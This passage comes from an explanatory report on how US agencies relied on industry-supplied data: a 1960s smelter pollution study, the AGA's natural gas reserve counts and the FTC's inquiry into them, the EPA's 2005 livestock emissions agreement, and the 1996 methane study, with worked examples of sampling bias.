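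At the October meeting, one participant warned that the industry might have to leave the country if it had to stop emissions before economical processes existed. Someone also said that the report would sway public opinion and shouldn't make controlling emissions sound easy and cheap. Another participant replied that the report was very unlikely to endanger the industry, because "the Liaison committee was created to help ensure that this does not happen".

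When Rodgers quoted this damaging reply to the senators, he left out the promise that followed it, that the study would be done reasonably and fairly. NAPCA also turned down two of the committee's requests at that meeting, as Rodgers acknowledged. Members had asked whether the report could be about conserving sulphur instead of controlling air pollution, and whether a preface could forbid anyone to copy the report or use it against the industry.

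The committee had more success with the draft final report in June 1969. A smelter can turn gas rich in sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid, but weak gas is expensive to treat, and older smelters diluted their gas with air to protect the equipment. In the draft, McKee predicted that smelters would soon adopt processes that gave off richer gas, and that this would do more for pollution control than anything else. The companies objected that McKee called control technically feasible without adequately discussing its "rather dismal economics". They also said the draft drew attention away from the weak gas at existing plants.

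The second objection was partly right. Richer gas would have made control cheaper wherever a company rebuilt its smelter, but old smelters were going to keep running for years. NAPCA's project officer had already told McKee that the draft's conclusions were not defensible. McKee admitted that they did not follow from the body of the report and agreed to rework them and include an estimate of how quickly the old processes would disappear. Both the agency and the companies were unhappy with the draft, so industry pressure alone does not explain the rewriting.

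### Why NAPCA worked this way

NAPCA needed the companies' goodwill to get figures. The minutes mention no legal power to demand them, and the staff behaved as if they had none. After the first aluminium meeting, Norman Plaks of NAPCA reported that the companies would probably give most of the cooperation the study needed if the antitrust question was settled and no company's competitive position suffered. The smelting companies had let McKee into nearly all their plants, but the data were still disappointing. One member explained that running a smelter was in many respects an art, and that much of the information did not exist.

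The National Council for Air and Stream Improvement (NCASI), the paper industry's research body, had a seat on the pulp committee. It had already begun a joint study of the industry's emissions with the Public Health Service in April 1967, based on questionnaires, according to NCASI's *Atmospheric Emissions from the Pulp and Paper Manufacturing Industry*. NCASI's *Atmospheric Pollution Literature Review 1969* records that members heard about the NAPCA study at the council's 1969 annual meeting. A speaker there also said openly that new mills using the kraft process, a common chemical method of pulping, should be able to keep their emissions of reduced sulphur gases to one or two pounds of sulphur per ton of pulp. But when the contractors wanted to know about the industry's current research, a committee member told them that they had everything the industry "wanted to report".

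The pulp companies also met before the formal session in July 1969 and put forward one spokesman, which made it harder for NAPCA to hear from a firm that disagreed with the rest. Rodgers contrasted this with advice from the head of the government's antitrust division, who in April 1970 urged companies to give agencies their views on feasibility and timing individually. The regulator Coglianese and colleagues describe, who looks for the firm with the least to lose by talking, would have had trouble identifying that firm at the session. Still, members contradicted one another in the meetings, for instance over the benefits of a treatment for spent pulping liquor.

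### Gaps in the minutes

Without the drafts and the finished reports, the minutes are better evidence of what members asked for than of which requests were met. Several members promised to send further comments in writing. In January 1970 the pulp committee ran out of time before it reached the chapter on emission rates, probably the most important one for a regulator. A few members went through it with Tucker and the contractors at an informal meeting the next morning, but the minutes give no detail of what changed.

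The minutes deliberately omit some information. Letters replace most speakers' names in the pulp minutes. In the smelting minutes for October 1968, a member begins to comment on whether recovering sulphur had to be profitable, and the rest of the paragraph is marked as deleted. The department's rules required a verbatim transcript of every industry advisory committee meeting, unless the head of the department or agency waived it, but only minutes for other advisory committees. The answer to Mr A's question about what kind of committee he was on therefore affected whether a transcript was required, although he may not have known this.

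### What became of the smelter study

Committee members said in October 1968 that Montana had slowed its legislation to wait for the smelter study. In November 1969 a NAPCA employee used the final study to prepare a document recommending that smelters remove 90% of the sulphur from their flue gases.

The following March, the American Smelting and Refining Company asked the Puget Sound air pollution board for permission to build an 1,100-foot chimney at its Tacoma smelter. Rodgers told the senators that the director of the NAPCA-funded study appeared as a key witness for the company, mainly to refute the 90% recommendation. The company's press release was headlined "McKee Report Misused, Company Representative States".

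Rodgers blamed the liaison committee for this, but the contractor may have believed what he said. NAPCA had assured the companies from the start that the study was for setting research priorities, and a survey of research needs might not support a 90% limit. Comparing the June 1969 draft with the final report would show how far the companies had weakened the case for control. Either way, NAPCA had paid for the country's best survey of smelter pollution, and the contractor then testified against its own recommendation.

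The study did not settle the argument between the metals industry and control agencies over whether the technology to control emissions was ready, which *Control Of Sulfur Oxide Emissions In Copper, Lead, And Zinc Smelting* (1971) describes as continuing. The warning that smelters might leave the country looks exaggerated beside a later forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1973) reported that two copper smelters might close because they could not pay for pollution controls, and that spending on controls could raise copper prices by 0 to 8%.

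Agencies could keep using studies of this kind for decades. Varga and Lownie (1969) did a similar study of steel plants for the government, *A Systems Analysis Study Of The Integrated Iron And Steel Industry*. The EPA cited it in the fifth edition of its handbook of emission factors, which are the average emissions per unit of output that agencies multiply by production to estimate total emissions.

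## Natural gas reserves counted by the industry's trade association

Until the late 1970s, the US government relied on an annual total of natural gas reserves that the industry's trade association, the American Gas Association (AGA), compiled and published. In *Natural Gas Reserves Estimates* (1979), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies used the AGA's figures without verifying them because no other comprehensive data existed.

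### Proved reserves and the price of gas

Proved reserves are the gas that companies have discovered and can produce with current technology at current prices and costs, so the figure depends partly on price. If new wells in a field would pay for themselves only at 30 cents per thousand cubic feet, but the legal maximum is 20 cents, the gas those wells would reach doesn't count until the maximum rises to 30 cents.

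The Federal Power Commission (FPC) set the maximum price for gas sold across state lines. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that the FPC had to regulate what producers charged interstate pipelines, and from 1960 the FPC set price ceilings region by region. Its job was to protect consumers from excessive rates, but in 1968 the Supreme Court accepted that it could also use price to encourage exploration. After that, evidence that gas was running out was an argument for a higher ceiling.

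In May 1969 the AGA reported the first fall in national reserves since its estimates began. According to the federal appeals court ruling *Federal Trade Commission, Appellant, v. Texaco, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), the report came soon after the FPC decided to reconsider its rates for gas from offshore southern Louisiana. Southern Louisiana as a whole produced about a third of the country's gas. Producers said the existing rates were too low to pay for new supplies. Towns that distributed gas replied that the producers were understating their reserves, and that much of the fall came from revisions to old estimates. If the towns were right, the fall was poor evidence that low prices had discouraged drilling.

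The Federal Power Commission (FPC) compared the American Gas Association's (AGA) reserve figures with the interstate pipelines' own reports. Dividing reserves by a year's production gives the number of years they would last at that rate. Between 1963 and 1969, this fell from 19 years to 13 on the AGA's figures and from 20 to 14 on the pipelines'. But a producer could hide gas it had not yet sold to a pipeline without affecting either set of figures, so the FPC's staff also asked producers for their unsold reserves in southern Louisiana and spot-audited their answers. In July 1971 the FPC found the AGA's data "reasonably reliable" for setting rates.

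GAO estimated in 1974 that increases in the price of gas at the well since 1969 had cost the major interstate pipelines about $1.1 billion over four years, although part of this covered higher state taxes and increases already written into contracts.

### How the association made its estimates

The AGA's Committee on Natural Gas Reserves divided the country into ten districts, each with a subcommittee. Subcommittee members usually worked for gas producers, and each generally estimated the reserves in fields where his employer was the main producer or had a stake. They were well placed to know these fields. When a company would not share confidential information about a field, the committee used other data, which could be older or less accurate. The AGA then added up the field estimates and published totals by state or region.

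The trade association did not publish its estimates for individual fields. It had an ordinary commercial reason to keep them secret, since rivals bidding for neighboring leases would have wanted them. But because only totals were published, outsiders could not check the estimate for any field. GAO listed the usual criticisms, which included weak guidelines for keeping assumptions consistent, no provision for audits, and a possible conflict of interest because the estimates could affect the price that members' employers received.

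FEE, a free-market foundation, answered that the buyers of gas made the estimates. The main committee had eight members from pipeline and distribution companies and only three from major oil companies, along with several federal officials. FEE's point is fair for the main committee, but the field estimates came from the subcommittees, whose members were mostly producers' employees.

When the AGA announced that proved reserves had fallen to 228.2 trillion cubic feet at the end of 1975, its president called for an end to federal price controls on new gas, according to *A. G. A. report on gas reserves*.

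### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 1970 Senator Philip Hart asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, to investigate claims that producers were withholding information on reserves to get higher rates. The FTC concentrated on southern Louisiana. William Diener, one of its first attorneys on the case, thought the early evidence suggested there was no collusion and advised his bureau either to widen the inquiry or to close it. The bureau continued the inquiry without widening it. Diener moved to the FPC in 1971 and to a gas pipeline company in 1973, which looked bad, but GAO found no evidence that he was directly involved in the FPC's dealings with the inquiry.

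The AGA let the FTC see its field estimates for southern Louisiana. To test them, the FTC needed the estimates that producers made for their own business, so it subpoenaed eleven companies in November 1971. Seven resisted, arguing that only proved reserves were relevant because the AGA collected nothing else. The FTC wanted every estimate, whatever the company called it.

In 1974 a judge restricted the FTC to documents on proved reserves, covering three years and a random sample of 100 of about 225 offshore fields. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of these limits in *Texaco*, partly because the FPC had already found the AGA's data accurate. The full court withdrew that opinion and ruled for the FTC in 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then the FTC had spent most of seven years arguing over access to documents, and the courts had not ruled on whether anyone had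 under-reported reserves.

The FTC also had trouble getting data from the FPC. In June 1973 the FPC refused to give it reserve estimates for individual fields, citing its own confidentiality order and laws protecting commercial and geological information. In October it agreed to share the estimates for 24 fields, on condition that FTC staff copy the figures by hand. GAO found that the FPC had not always cooperated fully, but found no evidence of deliberate delay.

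According to the magazine article *Where They're Still Needed*, John Wilson, then chief of the Federal Power Commission's Division of Economic Studies, told a Senate hearing that at least 13 major companies had submitted misleading if not false data. Wilson had examined the data himself, so his testimony deserves some weight, but it does not establish how much gas was missing from the American Gas Association's total.

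Companies were separately accused of holding back gas from offshore wells. A letter to the National Academy of Sciences describes the FPC's 1974 investigation of these wells. A company could have held back gas and still reported its reserves correctly.

### Two government counts

The Federal Power Commission's *National gas survey* (1973) included the agency's own estimate of reserves as of the end of 1970. Engineering teams studied 158 of the country's roughly 6,400 gas fields, and the staff projected a national total from them. That total was 9.8% lower than the AGA's, though it should have been higher if producers had been hiding gas.

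| Date of estimate | Government study | Government total | AGA total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | FPC engineers, 158 fields | 258.6 | about 286.7 |
| End of 1974 | Federal Energy Administration survey of operators | 240.2 | 233.2 |

*Trillion cubic feet. The 1970 AGA figure is calculated from the 9.8% difference, and the 1974 figure excludes gas in underground storage.*

Critics attacked the FPC's statistical methods and its focus on older, larger fields. Halverson, an FTC official, told senators that the sample seemed weighted towards places where under-reporting was least likely. His objection is reasonable. If the AGA correctly reported 200 trillion cubic feet in old fields but only 50 of the 80 trillion in new ones, engineers who visited only the old fields would find no error, even though the national total was 30 trillion too low. The objection explains how the study could have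 missed unreported gas, but it isn't evidence that there was any.

Congress then told the Federal Energy Administration (FEA), a temporary agency created during the energy crisis, to make a "complete and independent" analysis. The FEA had little time and few staff, so it sent questionnaires to the companies that operated the fields. Its *Final Report on Oil and Gas Resources, Reserves, and Productive Capacities* (1975) describes about 14,000 telephone calls to sort out some 30,000 missing or odd answers. The replies covered 95% of gas production. The FEA's estimate was only 3% above the AGA's, but many of the companies that replied also employed people who made the AGA's estimates.

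The FEA therefore commissioned engineering studies of 60 major oil and gas fields. In 34 of them, the engineers' estimates differed from the operators' by more than 20%. Even this check was not fully independent, because the engineers worked for private contractors with ties to the industry.

### Mistrust and uncertainty

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, and Ellen Tenenbaum argued in *The Politics of Mistrust* (1981) that distrust of the industry's numbers went further than the evidence justified. A review quoted in Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* calls the book the first major social-science study of how the inherent uncertainty of such estimates affects policy.

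The San Juan-Blanco gas field shows how large that uncertainty could be. The FEA's engineers put its reserves at 3.4 trillion cubic feet, the AGA at 4.6 and the operators at 6.5. Pressure readings were a poor guide to reserves because gas moved through the rock so slowly. Well spacing had also recently changed from one per 320 acres to one per 160, and it was not clear whether the extra wells would recover more gas or only recover it sooner. Someone who expected cheating could have read the gaps between the estimates as evidence that the AGA's figure was deliberately low or deliberately high.

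People were suspicious of official figures too. In late 1975 the Federal Power Commission forecast a gas shortage of 3.23 trillion cubic feet for the coming winter, while the Federal Energy Administration forecast 1.17 trillion. *The Riddle of the Gas Shortage*, published in Resources, describes the suspicion that somebody had contrived a "shortage-by-headline" to help the case for deregulation.

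People who mistrusted the industry had a good answer, which was that uncertainty makes bias harder to detect. At Hugoton, a huge field in Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, the FEA's engineers assumed that companies would keep pumping until the pressure fell to 25 pounds per square inch, while the AGA assumed they would stop at 55. The AGA's estimate was 2.6 trillion cubic feet lower, and this assumption accounted for 2.3 trillion of the difference. An engineer could pick the higher pressure to please his employer, and nobody could prove it. Critics could also say that the evidence of cheating was thin because the companies held it and had gone to court to avoid releasing it.

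But honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions, while a plan to make gas look scarce should produce mostly low estimates. The FEA compared its survey with the AGA's figures for what the AGA listed as the 50 largest gas fields. (GAO later wrote that nobody had made such a comparison, but the FEA had published it.)

| AGA estimate as a share of the survey's | Fields | AGA | FEA survey |
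|---|---|---|---|
| 50–89% | 15 | 21.6 | 28.5 |
| 90–109% | 20 | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| 110% or more | 15 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| All | 50 | 97.2 | 96.8 |

*Trillion cubic feet.*

The AGA's estimates were well below the survey's for 15 fields and well above them for another 15, and the errors nearly cancelled out. That looks much more like uncertainty than deliberate distortion. However, a field that the AGA had badly underestimated might not have made its list of the largest 50, so the comparison probably makes the AGA's estimates look better than they were.

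The FEA's engineers also studied five Louisiana fields for which the AGA had published figures, and the AGA's total was about 14% higher than the engineers'. This is evidence against the theory that producers were hiding gas in Louisiana, although five fields are a small sample and the estimates date from 1974, well after the FTC's inquiry had begun.

### The Energy Information Administration

Agencies trying to replace the AGA's figures also met resistance. In February 1975 the FPC ordered companies to report every reservoir they owned that supplied the interstate market. The companies sued, and in 1976 a court sent the order back, telling the FPC to justify its need for the data and to show that the companies had them. Federal agencies disagreed about whether to collect data from gas owners or field operators, and about which reserves counted as proved.

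In 1977 Congress moved the FEA and most of the FPC's functions into a new Department of Energy and set up a separate body within it, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), to collect data. A review team from several agencies had found that the FEA's data office needed more independence from the officials who made energy policy. The founding Act protects the figures from politicians as well as industry by letting the EIA's head collect and analyse data without approval from anyone else in the department, and publish statistical reports without any other federal official approving their substance.

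The EIA's survey of reserves was compulsory. Most of the roughly 10,000 operators had to report only totals by state or part of a state, but about 185 large operators, which produced some 85% of the oil and gas, had to report each reservoir. Government or contract specialists would audit a sample. Companies estimated that the first year would cost them between $325,000 and $3.4 million each, and many objected to reporting individual reservoirs. The White House budget office nevertheless cleared the form in about four months, whereas the waste-water inventory had taken six years. GAO approved of the approach but doubted that the government needed all the reservoir data, and it wanted the EIA to test the form first.

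The trade associations did not oppose the government taking over the reserve counts. The American Petroleum Institute, which counted oil reserves, said it would stop as soon as the government began. The AGA planned to stop too, after a few years of overlap to compare the two systems.

The EIA's series begins at about 207 trillion cubic feet for the end of 1977. The AGA had reported 228.2 trillion two years earlier, when the country was producing nearly 20 trillion a year. The first official count therefore continued the decline and did not reveal a large hidden stock. It can't show whether the estimates of 1969 and 1970 were honest, because companies could have corrected them in the meantime, and operators still supplied the figures.

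The AGA's list of estimators showed an obvious conflict of interest, which justified a government count whether or not anyone had cheated. Proving distortion would require showing that the estimates were wrong in the direction that helped producers, by more than honest disagreement could explain. The FTC was right to ask for companies' internal estimates to compare with the ones they gave the AGA. Even a large gap might have an innocent explanation, because a company bidding for a lease will count gas that it only expects to find, and the AGA counted only proved gas. It would be damning if a company's own estimate of the proved reserves in a field was higher than the one its employee gave the AGA at the same time.

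## Air emissions from livestock farms and the industry-funded monitoring study

When the EPA looked into air pollution from livestock farms in the late 1990s, nobody had good figures on emissions, not even the farmers. In 2005, producers of pigs, eggs, chickens and milk agreed to pay for a national emissions study, which the EPA would use to write methods for estimating any farm's emissions. In the meantime, the agency would not sue them for certain violations of air law. The EPA expected to start publishing the methods in 2009, but in August 2025 it was still taking comments on drafts.

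### Why the law needs an estimate

Large livestock farms keep thousands of animals in barns and often store the manure in open ponds called lagoons. The manure gives off ammonia, hydrogen sulphide and organic vapours, and dust rises from feed, bedding and dry manure. Most of the relevant US law applies only above a threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a farm counts as a major source and needs a permit if it emits more than a set amount of a regulated pollutant, ranging from 250 tons a year where the air is clean to 10 tons where it is most polluted. Two other laws required farms to tell emergency authorities if they released 100 pounds or more of ammonia or hydrogen sulphide in a day.

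To apply any of these thresholds, a regulator needs an estimate of the farm's emissions. For a barn with fans, researchers can multiply the concentration of a gas by the airflow. Suppose the fans move 50 cubic metres of air a second and each cubic metre contains 10 milligrams of ammonia. The barn emits half a gram a second, or about 95 pounds a day, which is just under the reporting threshold. If the fans run 10% faster on a warm day and the concentration stays the same, the barn exceeds the threshold. A lagoon has no fans, so researchers have to estimate its emissions from the wind and the gas concentrations nearby. Emissions also change with the seasons, so a few days of readings are a poor guide to the annual total.

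The EPA's older approach applied average emission factors from published studies to model farms. In 2003 the National Academy of Sciences reported that this method could not adequately estimate emissions from an individual farm, because farms differ too much. It recommended process-based models, which follow substances such as nitrogen from the feed through the animal and its manure to the air.

The EPA could also make a farm measure its own emissions, but it found this slow. Monitoring in a 2003 enforcement case showed that two large egg farms emitted 550 and 700 tons of particles a year, far above the highest threshold.

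### The 2005 agreement

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017) traces the deal to 2002, when representatives of pork, egg and other producers proposed a monitoring plan to the EPA. Negotiations took more than two years. The terms appear in the EPA's *Animal Feeding Operations Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2005).

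Each producer that signed paid a civil penalty without admitting to any violation. The owner of a single smaller farm paid $200. Others paid $500 per farm, or $1,000 for a farm with more than ten times the threshold for a "large" farm, which was, for example, 2,500 full-sized pigs or 700 dairy cows. Each producer's total was capped, so a company with 300 farms at $500 each owed $100,000 instead of $150,000.

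Producers also had to contribute about $2,500 per farm to the study and open their farms to the researchers if asked. The industry paid about $15 million in total. The EPA signed 2,568 agreements covering about 13,900 farms in 42 states. It estimated that these included more than 90% of the country's largest livestock farms. Too few turkey producers signed up to pay for monitoring, and the agreement did not cover beef cattle.

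In return, the EPA promised not to sue over past and continuing civil violations of the Clean Air Act's permit rules and the two reporting laws that involved emissions from barns and manure stores. It kept its power to prosecute crimes and to act against an imminent danger to health. A farm could lose its protection by ignoring a state or local order to stop a nuisance. The largest farms also had to send the emergency authorities a rough estimate of their ammonia emissions.

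The protection had no fixed end date. Once the EPA published a method for a type of barn or lagoon, a farm would have 60 days to certify that its emissions were below the thresholds, or 120 days to apply for permits and report its releases. The protection would then last until the farm filed its final certificate or until two years after its permit application, whichever came first. If the EPA decided that it could not produce a method, it had to notify the farms, and the protection would end 120 days later. The agreement did not cover the possibility that the EPA would neither publish a method nor decide that it could not produce one.

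The agreement did set an end date for one provision that helped the EPA. The pause on the legal time limits for suing over old violations would expire at the end of 2011 unless both sides extended it.

### Objections and the court challenge

Critics said in 2005 that farms already harming their neighbours might not have to install controls until 2010 or later. Some state officials feared that the deal would undercut their own enforcement. Many poultry producers also objected, arguing that Congress had never meant the reporting laws to apply to agriculture.

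In the Federal Register (2005), the government's official journal, the EPA replied to about 800 sets of comments on the agreement and changed only the time allowed for comments and signatures. It said that the agreement did not affect zoning, nuisance and most other state powers, and that it had brought very few federal cases against farms over air emissions anyway. It argued that ordering farms to measure their emissions would take longer because they would contest the orders in court for years. The EPA called its timetable the most aggressive that was reasonably possible.

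Producers relied largely on the same argument. They said that no farmer could tell whether he needed a permit while no reliable method existed, and that sharing the cost of a study was cheaper than monitoring every farm. Producers were paying for data that the government would otherwise have had to buy or obtain through litigation. The deal also gave them certainty at a low price.

The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board had to approve each agreement. Opponents asked to intervene in December 2005, according to the board's docket, and the board approved the first agreements the following month. Community and environmental groups then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that the EPA had in effect made a rule without following the required procedure. The court dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the deal was a good one. It held that the agreement was an exercise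 of the EPA's discretion over whom to sue, which courts generally can't review.

### Who ran the study

The industry set up a non-profit, the Agricultural Air Research Council, to manage the money for the National Air Emissions Monitoring Study. The council chose a science advisor, who wrote the study's detailed design and oversaw the work. Most of the researchers who took the measurements came from universities with agricultural departments. EPA staff audited the sites but collected no data.

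About thirty specialists from the EPA, industry, universities and environmental groups outlined the study, which was meant to cover the main kinds of farm in the main producing regions. The contractor would then propose a detailed plan and a list of candidate farms, and the EPA could approve the plan or send it back. The National Pork Producers Council's *Comments to NAEMS Research Group* (2025) therefore overstate the agency's role when they describe the study as "designed by EPA".

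| Animals | Farms monitored | States |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 11 | 4 |
| Dairy cows | 9 | 6 |
| Chickens (meat and eggs) | 5 | 4 |
| All | 25 | |

These counts come from Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group that commented on the EPA's drafts with 24 other organisations. The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 27 barns and lagoons on 23 farms. On either count, the researchers monitored less than 0.2% of the farms in the agreement.

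The plan was to take measurements for two years, to capture changes between seasons and from one year to the next. In barns, the researchers measured ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, organic vapours, carbon dioxide and three size classes of particles. At lagoons, they measured only ammonia, hydrogen sulphide and organic vapours. They also recorded the weather, the number of animals and how each farm handled its manure.

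The designers chose to measure a few farms thoroughly instead of many farms briefly, partly because moving the equipment cost money. The science advisor told the inspectors that the plan could be seen as a compromise between "compliance-minded EPA, budget-minded industry, and publication-minded universities". Several commenters warned in 2005 that so few farms could not represent all the building types, climates and manure systems, and GAO repeated the warning in 2008. The EPA had said in its original notice that measuring many more farms would be prohibitively expensive and add little.

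### The first drafts and the delay

The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board took until December 2006 to approve all the agreements, and the researchers finished monitoring in early 2010. Two years later, the EPA published its first drafts, which covered eight of the 36 planned combinations of pollutant and source: six pollutants from broiler-chicken houses, and ammonia from pig lagoons and dairy lagoons.

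The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, reviewed the drafts and reported in April 2013. It thought that the study had monitored too few sites for the size of the industry and that the models relied on variables that did not predict emissions accurately. The EPA had also pooled pig and dairy lagoons, which the board said it should separate, and the data on organic vapours from chicken houses were too poor to support a method. The board advised the EPA not to use the drafts for any farm outside its own dataset, which made them useless for their purpose. (Averages from a few sites cause similar trouble in estimates of methane from oil and gas.)

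Work then nearly stopped, and in 2017 the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that the EPA had neither revised the eight drafts nor begun the other 28. The office attributed this to the limits of the data, uncertainty about how to respond to the board, and a lack of staff and expertise. The key people behind the study plan had retired, and the EPA had moved most of the remaining staff to other work and stopped funding the contract to analyse the data. The EPA hired one new specialist and a student contractor in January 2017. It had also never decided how accurate the methods needed to be, so it could not have worked out beforehand how many farms to monitor.

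The EPA also planned to wait until it had final methods before considering two petitions, one received in 2009 to regulate livestock farms as a category of polluter and one received in 2011 to set national air standards for ammonia.

| Step | Expected in January 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ends | 2007 | Early 2010 |
| EPA begins publishing final methods | 2009 | Partial drafts in 2012 and a fuller set in November 2024, but nothing final by August 2025 |
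| Farms have any permits and controls they need | 2010 | Still waiting for final methods in August 2025 |

### The 2024 drafts

The EPA released 82 draft models in November 2024. A farmer would enter up to four figures, such as the temperature and the total weight of the animals, and the model would estimate the emissions. The EPA still lacked enough good data to model organic vapours, so it offered nine simple emission factors for them.

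The National Pork Producers Council and Earthjustice both pointed to results from the emission models that cannot be right. The council cited two 2025 journal articles by researchers with ties to four agricultural universities. One model tested in those articles predicted that 2,400 fattening pigs would give off about twice as much ammonia in one large barn as in two barns of 1,200. Earthjustice ran each model 1,000 times on inputs within the study's range, and ten of the models gave negative emissions in at least a tenth of the runs. The model for fine particles from one type of hen house did so most often, in 52% of runs.

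According to Earthjustice, part of the trouble is that the EPA fitted its models to the logarithm of emissions. In simplified form, such a model is ln E = a + bW, where E is a barn's emissions and W is the weight of its animals, so E = e^(a + bW). Each added tonne of animals multiplies the estimated emissions by the same factor. If the estimate for a barn of 1,200 pigs is 10 kilograms a day and adding another 1,200 quadruples it, the estimate is 40 kilograms for one barn of 2,400 pigs but only 20 for two barns of 1,200.

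Earthjustice asked the EPA to state the range of conditions in which each model works, correct the worst models and publish without further delay. The pork producers instead asked the agency to reconsider the whole approach. They said the models overestimated emissions from breeding barns and could lead to billions of dollars in capital costs. They also complained that the data were two decades old, and that feed, breeding and manure handling had changed since.

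Under the agreement, a farm loses its protection if it challenges the study's methods or data, but it can still criticise the EPA's models. The pork council is a trade association and did not sign as a farm, so it could criticise both the study and the models.

The comment period closed on 18 August 2025 with no date set for final methods, and the farms were still protected then. Even if the EPA has since published the methods, a farm that applied for a permit could remain protected for up to two years after applying, so its protection would probably still be in force in late 2026. The protection matters less than it did in 2005, because the law has since changed and no longer requires farms to report routine air emissions from animal waste.

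### What the delay cost

Earthjustice estimated the toll at about 140,000 early deaths since 2005. It took an estimate that ammonia from livestock waste caused about 6,900 deaths in a year, based on 2014 emissions, and extended it over two decades. This is an estimate of deaths from the pollution, only some of which would be due to the delay. In 2005 the EPA did not list ammonia among the farm pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act, so prompt permits might have prevented few of these deaths. National standards for ammonia could have prevented more, and the delay held up the petition for them.

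The science advisor's analysis also suggests that fewer farms would have needed permits than the critics supposed. Pig and egg farms could often emit more than 100 pounds of ammonia a day, but in areas with clean air they were unlikely to reach the 250-ton permit threshold for organic vapours or for particles small enough to inhale. He did not check the lower thresholds that apply in polluted areas.

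### Why it took so long

Emissions from farms are hard to measure, which explains some of the delay and the weakness of the models, but not why the study was so small. The $15 million spent comes to about $1,080 for each farm in the agreement. At the full $2,500 a farm, the fund would have been nearly $35 million, enough to monitor about twice as many farms at the same average cost. Fifty farms might still have been too few for the Science Advisory Board, but the EPA's claim that a larger study was unaffordable looks weak.

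A lack of staff best explains the delay from 2013 to 2017. The EPA Office of Inspector General interviewed people on several sides and did not list pressure from producers among the causes. Producers objected to the 2024 drafts long after most of the delay, and the environmental groups' own tests partly supported the producers' objections.

Industry had more influence on the terms of the deal. Producers proposed the study, and its budget depended on their payments. They also benefited from each year without final methods, although no one has shown that they slowed the work. *Petition re 2005 Air Consent Agreement* (2021), submitted to the EPA, called the result a "complete, bipartisan abdication" of enforcement over three presidencies. After the board's 2013 report, the EPA could have told chicken farmers that it had no sound method for organic vapours, which would have ended their protection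 for those emissions within months, but it never did so.

A fixed end date would have given producers a reason to press the EPA to finish. They could fairly have objected that they had paid for the study and did not control the agency's staffing, and that a deadline would expose them to lawsuits before they could estimate their emissions. But a farm could have measured its own emissions, as the two egg farms did in 2003. No date was set, and the delay has strengthened the producers' case for starting again, because the measurements they paid for now describe farms as they were nearly twenty years ago.

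## Methane in the US oil and gas emissions inventory

The EPA publishes a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions every year. Methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, leaks at every stage from the well to the customer's meter. Nobody can measure every valve, so the EPA has long relied on averages of the kind that worked so badly for livestock farms. It multiplies an emission factor, the average emissions from one type of equipment, by the number of pieces in use. If the average compressor of one type leaks 3 tonnes a year and the country has 2,000 of them, the inventory records 6,000 tonnes. The total can be right even if most compressors leak more or less than the average, as long as the ones that were measured are representative of the rest.

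The EPA took its older emission factors from one large study, as an early EPA account of the inventory explains. The gas industry helped pay for that study. The EPA has since replaced many of those factors.

### The 1996 study

The EPA and the Gas Research Institute, the industry's research body, jointly funded and managed the study, which the engineering firm Radian carried out between 1991 and 1996. The sponsors wanted to know whether switching from coal and oil to gas would slow global warming. Gas gives off less carbon dioxide when it burns, but methane leaks could cancel the benefit, so the industry stood to benefit from a low figure. In the summary volume, Harrison, Shires and colleagues (1996) estimated 1992 emissions at 314 ± 105 billion cubic feet, or about 1.4% of the gas produced. They concluded that gas contributed less to warming than coal or oil.

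The methods volume of EPA's *Methane Emissions from the Natural Gas Industry* (1996) explains that random sampling of sites was impossible because no complete list of wells and other sources existed and owners could refuse to take part. Radian instead picked companies at random from lists such as the members of the Gas Research Institute and the American Gas Association (AGA). It then asked the companies that agreed to take part to choose "representative sites" and not "one-of-a-kind facilities".

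To estimate how much equipment the country had, the team used data from 50 production sites run by 32 companies, 14 of them surveyed only by telephone. Some sites were whole fields with hundreds of wells. The team also used data from 21 of about 1,700 compressor stations on transmission pipelines. It measured or calculated emissions for only a small percentage of the sources in each category.

Even the equipment counts depended on judgement. The methods volume gives an invented example of five sites with 579 separators (vessels that separate gas from liquids) and 1,574 wells. Dividing total separators by total wells gives 0.37 separators per well, but averaging the five sites' own ratios gives 0.67. Applied to the country's 276,000 gas wells, the first method gives about 102,000 separators and the second about 185,000. Radian almost always used the first, reasoning sensibly that a site with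 many wells represents more of the industry.

An advisory committee with members from industry and government reviewed the work, and a separate industry panel reviewed the technical details. The EPA research office's quality rules covered some of the equipment counts but none of the emission data, which came from industry or published sources. Despite industry's involvement, the study found that pneumatic devices, which use gas pressure to operate valves, were the largest source of methane in gas production. Nobody had previously considered them a major source.

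### Rare large sources

An average from a few sites is most likely to mislead when a handful of sites emit most of the gas. Suppose 990 of 1,000 sites emit 1 kilogram of methane an hour and the other ten, perhaps because a valve has stuck open, emit 200 kilograms each. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. A researcher measures 30 sites at random and multiplies their average by 1,000 to estimate the total.

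| Large sites in the sample | Chance | Estimated total (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1,000 |
| One | 23% | 7,633 |
| Two or more | 3% | 14,267 or more |

About three times in four, the researcher's estimate is a third of the true total. No single sample of 30 sites can come close to the true total, although the average over many samples would be correct. To have a 95% chance of including at least one large site, the researcher would have to visit about 260 sites.

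The usual margin of error doesn't show what a sample has missed either. It depends on how much the sampled sites differ, and 30 sites that each emit 1 kilogram don't differ at all. Radian calculated its 33% margin from the number of measurements and the variation among them, so it could not account for types of failure that were missing from the sample.

Now suppose operators choose the sites. An operator asked for a representative site will reasonably, and without lying, leave out the one with the broken valve or fix it before the measurements. If every operator does this, the chance of finding a large source falls from 26% to zero. A bigger sample doesn't help, because measuring all 990 ordinary sites still gives an estimate of 1,000 kilograms.

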